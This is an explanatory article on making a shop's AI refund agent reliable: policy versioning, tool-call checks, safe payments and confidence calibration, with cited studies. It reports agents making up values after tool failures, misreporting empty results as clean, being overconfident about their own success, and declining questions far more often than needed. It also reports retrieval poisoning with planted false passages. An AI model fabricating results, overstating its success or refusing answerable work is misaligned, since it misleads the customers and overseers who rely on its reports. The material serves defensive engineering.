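Suppose the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 for orders placed on or after 1 October, but the old policy page is still in the index. A customer wants to return an unopened lamp 20 days after delivery, and the search finds both the old and new pages.

Relying on the newest document isn't always safe, because an amendment may replace only part of a rule. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives a construction example in which a station's concrete grade depends on a chain of changes across three documents. The station box now needs grade 40, but retaining walls not attached to it may stay at grade 30.

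*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities for a US consumer credit product and applied a policy that had been superseded. The paper's remedy leaves the choice of version to ordinary software. It keeps the approved versions that are in force today, takes the one with the highest version number, and sends the case to a person if none is left. The shop needs a slightly different procedure, because it has to filter by order date and a version number can't rank the general policy against a holiday promotion:

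1. The harness looks up the order date and keeps only the clauses that the shop has approved and that applied on that date.
2. If one version remains, the agent decides from it, and the harness logs the document, the version and the time.
3. If no version remains, the harness sends the case to a person.
4. If several remain, the agent works out the refund under each. If the results agree, it goes ahead and reports the duplicate. If they differ, it pays nothing, tells the customer that a colleague will decide, and gives the reviewer each clause with its dates.
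5. Whoever settles the case also corrects the index, so that the next customer doesn't run into the same conflict.

The customer gets a refund under the 30-day rule if she ordered the lamp on 28 September, but she is too late if she ordered it on 2 October. Neither decision depends on how confident the agent is.

An agent shouldn't treat a past exception as a rule either. In a scenario from *CAGE-1* (2026), an agent answering a question about staff leave finds an outdated policy page and remembers an exception made for another employee. The agent is expected to follow the current policy, ignore the old page and pass any request for an exception to a person. The refund agent should do the same if it remembers that the shop once took back a lamp after 25 days.

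The procedure can't detect a mistake in an approved, current clause. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added false passages to a properly signed document collection, then asked their system 30 questions again that it had previously answered correctly. It got none of them right. It gave the planted answer to 14, and 13 of those answers passed all the researchers' checks.

The shop can also look for conflicts before customers find them. *Policy Central* (2026), which compares police policies, defines a conflict as two requirements that nobody can satisfy together, such as when one page requires two hours of annual training and another requires four. *GVD* (Sediqin, 2026) groups versions of the same document and refers only consequential changes to a person. On 120 company documents, the system scored 0.94 for identifying how rules related, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. *CLASH*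 (2026) collects possible contradictions, then checks each one in its original context. On three real sets of policies, this worked far better than giving a model all the text at once. A small shop can probably manage with one employee reading the returns pages whenever they change.

### The cost of declining too often

Every unnecessary refusal costs the shop $4 for a review. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of all questions, although the documents lacked the answers to fewer than 2%. At that rate, the refund agent would send 111 cases a day to a person, which would cost $444. That would be worthwhile if it prevented at least six wrong refunds a day.

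Setiawan's conflict check would be much harder to justify. If it discarded 49.8% of the refund agent's 886 error-free cases, the shop would pay about $1,765 a day for unnecessary reviews. Mistakes at the policy step affect about 20 cases a day, or $1,600 in wrong refunds, so the check would lose money even if it caught every one. The version procedure is cheaper because it declines only when the clauses don't settle the outcome. If that happened in 30 cases a day, the reviews would cost $120, and preventing two wrong refunds would save more than that.

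The $4 covers only the reviewer's time. It leaves out the customers who have to wait for money they are owed.

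## Checking tool calls against documentation and the live system

A current policy clause can support what the agent tells a customer about refunds, but it isn't enough to show that a particular payment is right, because the payment must also follow the payment tool's rules and match the order's current state.

Suppose a customer writes, "I sent back the kettle from order 70418. When do I get my money?" The shop's order numbers have six digits, and she has left the 9 out of 704198. The agent finds no order 70418, so it picks the closest-looking number, 704180, and requests a refund of $60. That order is for another customer's desk lamp. The money will go to the wrong person unless the harness checks the call, however clear the policy on kettles is.

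### The tool's documentation and schema

A model needs an accurate description of a tool to call it correctly. In 2023, researchers were still trying to get models to find and use unfamiliar software interfaces. API-Bank, an early test from that year, covered 73 tools, and Albayaydh and colleagues note that later tests covered thousands. Today the harness usually puts the tool descriptions in the prompt, so their accuracy is a more pressing concern.

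*Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) classifies repairs to software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Fifteen of the repairs corrected the declared structure of a tool's inputs, and five corrected a tool's name. Tool descriptions also go out of date. Shah and colleagues recorded a project whose tests began failing after OpenAI changed its interface. The harness should therefore load each description from the running service instead of keeping its own copy.

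Software can enforce only one part of the description, the schema, which lists the tool's arguments with their types and permitted values. Before running a call, the harness checks that the tool exists, that no required argument is missing, and that every value has the right type and format. In a test by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), Gecko, a system that simulates tools, caught 100% of such errors. Some rules are stated only in words, such as that a stock-price tool needs the ticker "AAPL" and not "Apple Inc." Gecko uses a language model to check these rules, and it caught 63% to 71% of the errors. The test used GPT-4o and two smaller models, so current models would probably catch more.

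The refund for order 704180 passes the schema check because the order number has six digits and the amount is a positive number. The order also exists.

A schema is much more useful when it lists the values that exist. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) tested an agent running on Qwen3-32B with 72 questions about simulated factories and a warehouse. When the agent could enter any identifier, it invented one in 31 cases. For example, it looked up a bonding station as "BOND-1", but the station's identifier in the database was "S4". The agent found no records and reported that the station had no quality problems, when it was actually the worst on the line. When the schema offered only existing identifiers, the agent invented none and got all 72 results right.

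Zero invented identifiers is the expected result with a list, since the software rejects anything not on it. The 43% figure without a list comes from one model and shouldn't be assumed for others. Chethan reports in the text that 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results, but the table seems to count 27 empty results separately, so it's unclear how often the agent mistook its own error for a good result.

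The shop can use the same idea by letting the agent choose only from a list of the logged-in customer's orders. Order 704180 wouldn't be on that list. The agent could still pick the wrong order from the list, and if a customer writes without logging in, the agent has no list to choose from.

A schema check alone can miss most of a coding agent's bad calls. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs and found that 43.9% contained at least one call that didn't fit the environment, such as a request to open a file that didn't exist. Of the 9,595 such calls, only about 13% broke a tool's schema. The paper's checker inspects the live files and installed packages without changing anything. Its alarms were right 94% of the time, and its overall score implies that it caught roughly 72% of the bad calls. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with almost 18 seconds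 for the best language model tested. In a live test on 79 tasks, the warnings saved time and computing costs, but the agent didn't solve noticeably more tasks.

### Where each argument came from

The next step is to check where the agent got the value. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software, counts a value as invented if neither the user's input nor the record of the run supports it. Ordinary software can search both sources for the order number. The customer wrote 70418, so the harness should stop the payment for order 704180 unless a tool has returned that number.

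But the agent has probably looked up order 704180 before trying to refund it, so a simple search will find the invented number in a tool result. The harness has to trace the number back to its first appearance. That was in the agent's own lookup, so the number still has no source.

A correct value can also have no exact match, for example because the agent reformatted a date, used a default from the schema, or calculated an amount. The harness can check a refund amount by recalculating it from the prices in the order. When the check is less straightforward, developers often ask a language model to judge the value, but these judges have a serious weakness.

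*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the source of a correct value is missing from the judge's input, as happens in practice when harnesses shorten long tool results. The researchers put the correct value either near the start of a long result or past the cutoff, and left a wrong value visible in both cases. When the source was visible, judges scored a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one 92% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the judge. When the source was cut off, this fell to between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. The judges tended to accept whichever value was visible.

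Giving three of the judges the full history fixed this problem but didn't help with values that had no matching text anywhere. Ma and colleagues got better results by having a separate model read the whole history and write down the expected value and its source before they showed it the agent's choice. The order matters, because when they instead gave judges every passage that contained the agent's value, three of the four accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the fourth and largest accepted only two.

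For the kettle, the separate model would probably write that the customer gave the incomplete number 70418 and that the right order is unknown. That is a good reason to ask her, or to search her account for a kettle.

### Reading the order before paying

Tracing the number to its source won't always catch the mistake. If the agent had searched for similar order numbers and the tool had returned both 704180 and 704198, both would be traceable to a tool result. The harness therefore needs to look up the order in the database before it pays. Order 704180 belongs to a different account and contains a lamp, so the refund fails because neither the account nor the item matches the request.

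The harness, the software around the agent, should do this reading itself. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), it takes its facts directly from the official records, so the model can't satisfy a rule just by saying that the customer has approved something. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a similar refund. The agent has found order 4821 and checked the return policy, but the software blocks the payment because the order's return status is "not_shipped" and the rule requires "received".

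*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the tested system closest to the shop's. Software copied every record the agent read into a separate ledger, which the model saw at each turn. Before any change to an account or order, the software checked the request against the ledger. In the retail tests, for example, it checked that the order belonged to the customer, that an order being returned had been delivered, and that the refund used a payment method already on record. The ledger reflected each change only after the agent read the record again.

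Kimi K2.5's single-try success rate in retail rose from 57.5% to 70.6%, and the share of tasks it solved on all four tries rose from 24.6% to 41.2%. Two other models also improved in retail. In telecom support, however, single-try success fell by 4 to 14 percentage points for all three models. The simulated customer could also change settings there, so the ledger could become outdated. Nearly all the remaining telecom failures were steps the agent should have taken but didn't, and checking proposed calls can't fix those.

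*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) isolates the effect of blocking, using a harness that refused any change until the agent had recorded a successful verification. None of 467 changes went through too early under this rule, compared with 4.3% without it. The rule reliably prevented the error it targeted but didn't clearly improve task success, which was 49.0% with the rule and 46.2% without it.

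When a check fails, it's safer for the harness to return an error and let the agent try again than to substitute order 704198 itself and pay. *TwinCheck* (2026) points out that an unnecessary replacement can create a new failure. The error does have to name something the agent can do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) gives the example of a message that tells the reader to run a command, which is useless to an agent that can't open a terminal. "This order belongs to another account; search by the customer's email address" would work here.

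An order can also change after the harness reads it but before the harness pays the refund. If a colleague refunds the kettle by hand in that time, the harness still has the order recorded as "not refunded" and pays a second time.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced changes like this into a test database between the check and the write. Software that checked the record before writing to it made an unsafe change in 45.5% of cases, exactly as often as software that didn't check at all. That figure depends on how many dangerous changes the researchers scripted, so it isn't an estimate for real shops. When the database checked the condition as part of the write, there were no unsafe changes in 3,520 attempts. For the shop, the instruction would be "mark this order as refunded only if it isn't refunded already".

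A common alternative is to give each record a version number and refuse the write if the number has changed. This was also safe, but it blocked 80% of the harmless changes, such as an added note. The version number must come from the harness, too. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

With card payments, an outside company moves the money, so the shop's database can't check the order and pay the refund in one operation. The shop can instead mark the order as "refund in progress", if it isn't already marked, and then send the payment. *LEANGUARD* uses a similar reservation to prevent a second attempt while the outcome of the first is unknown.

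### Previewing the effect and reading the result

A preview shows what a call would do without running it. For the wrong order, it would read "$60 for a desk lamp, to another customer's card", which is much easier to reject than a six-digit number.

*DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving agents in a simulated city, suggests that agents often have the information they need but misjudge what their plans will do. Its remedy lets the agent try up to four plans on a copy of the city before acting. When no such copy exists, Zhang and colleagues have a language model imitate the tools. Letting Gemini 3 Pro practise this way raised its score on a tool-calling benchmark from 80.0% to 85.2%. But an imitation can be wrong about the real system, and a model that misreads an order may also predict the wrong effect, so the shop should have the payment software calculate the preview itself.

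After the payment, the harness reads the record again, usually because it may be unclear whether the payment failed. A payment can go through without the confirmation arriving, and an agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failure and retries will pay twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated such faults. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the ordinary agent produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent whose harness checked the state before retrying. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of checking, because they had told the ordinary agent to retry without checking the state. They also did only 25 runs per setting.

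Their harness also attaches a key to each action so that a service that supports such keys will carry out the same request only once. The key depends partly on the time, so a late retry could get a new key and count as a new request. For refunds, one fixed key per approved payment is safer. The check can also fail if the database is slow to show the change, so the harness needs an "unknown" result in addition to "paid" and "not paid", and should wait and read again while the result is unknown. In a separate run, agents that checked but never retried did slightly better than those that checked and then retried, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

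An agent's own account of its tool calls can't replace checking them against the documentation and the live system. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes models that got no usable result from a tool and then made up a value or treated missing data as zero. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), some models wrote a tool call and the final answer in a single output. The harness accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool, so it was partly at fault.

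Reading the result for order 704180 would come too late to prevent the mistake. The record would show that $60 went out as the agent requested, and only a comparison with the customer's message would reveal the mistake.

### A free-running agent against a constrained one

All these checks let the agent propose anything and then reject some of its proposals. Another approach is to leave the agent fewer decisions. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, April 2026) compared the two approaches in static code analysis, which examines a program without running it. The task was to turn a plain-English question, such as how user input reaches a database, into a search of the code with a tool called Joern.

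In the constrained design, the model filled in a form by choosing from five types of query and a fixed set of fields, and adding names from the program where needed. Ordinary software checked the form and translated it into Joern's query language, which the model never saw. The free-running agent had five tools, including one for writing its own queries, and up to ten steps in which to call them, read the results and compose an answer. In a third design, the model was given documentation and examples and wrote the query directly.

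Each design made 60 attempts, three at each of 20 tasks. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the right result in 58.3% of attempts, direct writing in 43.3% and the agent in 25.0%. The agent never solved a task that the form couldn't, and it used about eight times as much text. It sometimes misread a large result, kept exploring without reaching an answer, or found the right answer but reported it wrongly.

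The result applies only partly to the shop. Narasimhan wrote both the tasks and the translation software, which covered all of them. That design couldn't have handled a question that didn't fit the form, while an agent might have. The scoring was also harder on the agent, because it compared the agent's written answer with the tool's raw output. Giving the agent credit for partly correct answers raised its score to 35%, still far below the form's. The models are old, and newer ones are much better at using tools over many steps. With two small models, the form beat direct writing by only 3 to 5 percentage points, because the models often filled it in incorrectly.

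Some agents with tools do well. In *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues, 2026), an agent sorted concepts into a hierarchy. Software held the hierarchy, and the agent could change it only through a fixed set of editing tools. The agent beat simpler prompting methods on most measures, though at a much higher cost. So the loop itself may be less of a problem than loosely defined actions and results that the model has to interpret.

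Refunds work well with a form. The agent can select the customer's order, the items and the reason, and ordinary software can calculate the amount and build the payment request. A fixed form would get in the way when the agent reads unusual complaints or searches for missing facts, so it can do those tasks without one.

### Valid calls that serve the wrong plan

Suppose another customer writes that her kettle arrived dented and asks the shop for a replacement. The agent refunds her instead. This mistake passes every check because the order, amount and card are correct, the policy allows refunds for damaged goods, and the payment goes through only once.

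The checks compare a call with rules and records, so they can't show whether it serves the customer's request unless someone has made that a rule too. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their written conditions didn't cover, and the check caught none of them. The checks also miss the error when an agent stops too soon, because there is no call to check. In Uddin and colleagues' error analysis, missed actions accounted for 70% of LedgerAgent's remaining failures, often because the agent handed the customer to a person when it could have finished the job.

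If the checks caught every wrong order at step two, they would prevent up to 20 wrong refunds a day, worth $1,600. The agent misreads the customer's message at step one about as often, and the checks will miss most of those errors.

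## Getting a confidence score for a step or a whole run

The refund for the dented kettle passed every check, although the customer had asked for a replacement. Fixed rules will keep missing cases like this, because nobody can write a rule for every misunderstanding. A confidence score might catch some of them, if it is lower for misunderstood requests than for others. The score can cover a single step, such as the choice of order, or the whole run.

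### Calibration and ranking

If a score is calibrated, 90% of the refunds scored at 90% are correct. If it ranks well, correct refunds tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Many scores have only one of these properties, so the shop has to measure both.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the shop sorts *n* past cases into bins with similar scores, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of cases that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

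ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share right in bin m − average score in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin *m*. ECE changes with the number of bins, so small differences in it mean little.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each score c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better. If the true chance of success is *p*, reporting a confidence of *p* does better on average than reporting anything higher or lower.

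For ranking, researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_i > c_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + ½ P(c_i = c_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0)

A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the wrong cases tend to get the higher scores.

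Suppose the agent handles ten refunds and gets eight right. One scoring method gives every refund a confidence score of 80%. Another gives 95% to the eight correct refunds and 60% to the two wrong ones.

| Scoring method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every refund | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 95% if correct, 60% if wrong | 0.16 | 0.074 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which refunds to review, because any threshold sends either all ten to a person or none. The other method is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 80% would send only the two wrong refunds to a person, and the shop would spend $8 on reviews to save $160.

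Calibration is also much easier to repair. With enough past cases, the shop can work out that a refund scored 60% is almost certainly wrong, and relabel the scores accordingly. Relabelling can't fix the constant score, because every refund gets the same score whether it is right or wrong.

### Where a score can come from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent for one. The agent writes "90%" next to its refund request, which adds only a few words and works with any model. But like an agent's explanation of its own mistakes, the number is not a reliable guide to what produced the decision. Lin and colleagues note that models tend to state high, round numbers, and that training on human preferences can make this worse. Irrelevant documents in the prompt can also raise the number, as the experiments with noisy retrieval showed.

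Token probabilities avoid asking. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. The product of these probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer, so developers often take the geometric mean over the *L* tokens instead:

score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities. Even when they do, the score reflects how predictable the wording was, which isn't quite the same as whether the claim is true. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score even though both answers name the same city. It may also assign a high probability to every digit when it copies a wrong order number from its own history.

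A third source is agreement. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks how often the answers match. Semantic entropy does this by meaning. Another model groups answers that imply each other, and the software calculates

H = −Σ p_k ln(p_k)

where p_k is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose the shop asks five times for the return period. Four answers say 30 days in different words and one says 14 days. The entropy is 0.50, compared with 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

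Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. It also works better for statements than for actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls can return different results if the data has changed between calls. Repeating a whole run also repeats its side effects. If the shop reran the refund agent five times with the real payment tool, it could pay the customer five times.

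With self-review, the model reads the record of the finished run and judges whether it succeeded. It can state its confidence as a percentage, or the software can read the probability that the model assigns to the word "True", a method known as P(True). Self-review takes one extra call. A model that misread the customer's message during the run may misread it again during the review.

The last source is a verifier, a separate model that must be trained on runs people have labelled. It can go out of date when the shop changes the agent or its tools.

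*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares all of these except trained verifiers. It runs five mostly small models on 478 tasks with tools, including customer service for a simulated shop, airline and telecom company, and checks how well each score separates successful runs from failed ones.

Token probabilities performed worst relative to the effort they required. A run has many turns, so someone has to choose how to combine their scores, and that choice could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B in telecom, one method gave an AUROC of 0.73 and another gave 0.23. Results also varied by domain. Scoring each run by its least certain turn gave gpt-4o-mini 0.72 in the shop and 0.24 in telecom. Of 240 results with token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

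Self-review did better on the whole. P(True) scored 0.75 to 0.85 on one general set of tool tasks, but only 0.23 to 0.66 in the airline tests. The best self-review score in the shop tests was 0.71, which is useful but far from reliable.

Agreement among three extra runs was often the best confidence score, especially when the software compared which tools each run had used, or when another model judged whether two runs had reached the same outcome. The version with a model as judge reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B in the airline tests. It reached only 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini in telecom, where only 11% of runs succeeded and the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures.

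The samples were small (the airline had 50 tasks), so the exact order of the methods is uncertain, but the instability is harder to dismiss. A shop that picks a score because it worked well elsewhere could easily end up with one that gives wrong refunds higher confidence than correct ones.

### How overconfident agents are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success on long tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted the tasks. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success.

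This second agent saw only the task and the existing code when it made its estimate before the work, and also saw the proposed solution when it made its estimate afterward. In a variant, it was told to look for bugs in the solution before giving a number. It could read and search files throughout, but couldn't run code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a bug hunt |
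|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate. Its estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before seeing the solution than after. For example, the estimating agent gave one task a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact setting in the Chromium browser that it couldn't look up. After reading the solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. They may be right, but with 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically significant,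 so the safer conclusion is that seeing the finished work didn't clearly help.

Bug hunting made the estimates less inflated. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. On one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. Bug hunting cost $0.52 a task, more than twice the $0.23 for an ordinary review.

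Part of this improvement comes simply from lowering the estimates overall. GPT's estimates dropped by about 12 points for failed solutions and 11 for successful ones, so looking for bugs did almost nothing to help it tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower ECE, 0.01, by rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known outcomes. With an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled scores are probably nearly constant. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Looking for bugs seems to have helped these two models distinguish failures from successes, though again the sample is too small to be sure.

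Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average stated confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed. So a drop in stated confidence is not much help in predicting failure.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't remove overconfidence either. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models' solutions, while Gemini rated GPT's higher than its own, and both were overconfident about all the solutions. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

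Newer models still have this weakness. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. When they simply asked it for a probability, its ECE was 0.20 on software tasks, where 73% of runs succeeded, and 0.58 on office tasks, where 39% did. Its AUROC on the office tasks was 0.50, no better than chance.

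The refund agent gets about 89% of its cases right, so a reviewer that gives every case a 95% confidence score would be off by only 6 points, far less than Gemini's 55. But giving every case the same score wouldn't help the shop find the 114 bad ones.

### Why step scores can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying an agent's step scores to get a score for the whole run can fail even when every step score is calibrated. Lin and colleagues show why with a coin example.

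Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed if a hidden coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of one half is calibrated for both. The product of the scores is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time, so the scores and their product stay the same, but the run never succeeds. No formula that uses only the step scores can distinguish these two cases, because the scores don't include the dependence between the steps.

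Overconfidence at each step can matter more than correlation between the steps' errors. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions and multiplied its stated confidence in each answer to get a run score. The step scores had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20, and the run scores had an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as the correlation. If the refund agent stated 99% confidence at each of six steps but was right 98% of the time, the run score would imply 59 faulty cases a day instead of 114.

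King and colleagues score a finished run by multiplying scores for claims about the run instead of scores for its steps. A model breaks "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims that must all be true. It attaches evidence from the run to each claim and marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. Another model call scores each claim separately, and the software multiplies the scores.

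For the dented kettle, the claims might be that the customer asked for a refund, that the order is hers, that the policy allows it and that the amount is right. She asked for a replacement in her message, which undermines the first claim. If that claim gets 10% and the others get 98% or 99%, the refund scores about 10%. A reviewer can also see which claim caused the low score.

With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B doing the scoring, ECE was between 0.09 and 0.13 on three sets of tasks, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when the same model just output a confidence number. Scoring cost 4 to 7 cents a run, so scoring all 1,000 refund cases would cost $40 to $70 a day.

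Ranking didn't improve overall with this model. AUROC was 0.57, 0.62 and 0.65 on the three sets, compared with 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65 from simply asking, and on software runs by Claude Opus 4.7 it was 0.54 instead of 0.64. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring, ranking improved, with AUROC rising from between 0.50 and 0.57 to between 0.62 and 0.67. Multiplying numbers below one always lowers the score, and lower scores look better calibrated when the original ones were too high. This can't be the whole explanation, because King and colleagues report that the advantage remains after rescaling. Still, the method is clearly better at fixing inflated scores than at finding bad runs. It also assumes that the claims are independent once the run is known. If two of them depend on the same doubtful order number, the product counts that doubt twice, as in the coin example where both steps succeed on heads.

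### Confidence over the course of a run

The shop needs its score just before step five, when the money moves. Most calibration tests measure only the end of a run or average over all of it. Lin and colleagues instead asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end, and compared the answers with the outcome.

Two agents answered 300 questions that required looking things up, with at most six steps per question. Two others did simulated household tasks, one in 512 runs and the other in 416, with at most 50 steps per run. For comparison, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted success from the step number alone. In the table, the gap is the average stated chance of success minus the share of runs that succeeded, in percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence.

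| Agent and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | Ranking compared with the step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −9.6 | +28.6 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +24.5 | +60.8 | Better |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −11.7 | +42.0 | Worse |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30.1 | +83.2 | Worse |

The step number is a hard baseline for a confidence score to beat. Successful household runs finished early and failing ones continued toward the step limit, so a run still going at step 45 was probably going to fail. The step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, while stated confidence gave 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's stated confidence was worse than random guessing, which would give 0.5.

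All four agents became more overconfident late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 estimates. Pooling all the steps hides this. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end, but its pooled calibration error of 12.5 points didn't show the change. Rescaling its scores with one formula for all steps cut the pooled error to 2.8 points but barely changed the late overconfidence. For Llama, rescaling brought the pooled error to nearly zero by giving almost every step the same score, as in the ten-refund example.

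So the shop should check calibration at step five separately. It doesn't need a huge sample to start. In the question-answering runs, rescaling with 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and with 200 it almost always did. Extra labels didn't improve the ranking. The refund agent takes the same six steps every time, so the shop will probably learn very little from the step number, and stated confidence has an easier baseline to beat there than in the household tasks.

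Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating a confidence at each step that matched the outcome of the whole run. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

Some of that gain comes from step number and output length. A formula that used only those two scored 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained model in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one was near chance, so the trained model had learned something beyond them. In further tests with a live agent, it mostly predicted which tasks the agent would fail, often from the first step. It was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same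 task. For the shop, such a score might help send difficult complaints to a person at the start, but it would be less likely to reveal that the agent had just picked the wrong order in an easy case.

### Finding the mistake with a judge or a trained verifier

A score would be more useful to a reviewer if it pointed to the faulty step. Rahman and colleagues used TRAVERSE, their collection of agent runs with hand-labelled first mistakes, to test whether models can find that step. They gave 1,423 runs to six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each to identify the first wrong step.

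The judges named the right step in 7% to 27% of the software runs that contained a mistake, and in 23% to 32% of those in a computer terminal. They did better on data analysis in biology, where runs averaged about ten steps and the best judge was right 63% of the time. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 22% of the time and came within three steps 49% of the time. Being within three steps helps a person who has to read a 100-step run, but it's less useful for the refund agent, which has only six steps.

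Detecting whether a run contains any mistake at all is easier, and Rahman and colleagues report better results for it. They use F1, which combines the share of faulty runs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best F1 was 70% for software runs and 88% for terminal runs. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the terminal runs were faulty. A judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%. Five of the six judges scored below this baseline on software runs.

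The judges also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32%. Switching judges could therefore greatly change the number of escalated refunds, even if the agent stayed the same.

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, from a model with 4 billion parameters, much smaller than the judges. It learned from 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs, first by imitating written analyses that matched the human labels and then by reinforcement learning on its own analyses. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier that calls every step correct would score fairly well on average. To prevent this, for runs with a mistake, Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout recognised by the share of wrong steps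 it caught, so that approving every step or rejecting every step earned zero for this part of the reward. A smaller part of the reward depended on the verdict for the whole run.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges on runs it hadn't seen. It could also locate them in the biology runs, though its training included no biology. Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, this solved 90.2% of the tasks, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the choosing and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6.

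The gain on software tasks was small. Choosing with Scout solved 78.0% of them, compared with 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash chose and 76.8% for the best agent working alone. The result on terminal tasks is more convincing, but that test has only 89 tasks, and Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks.

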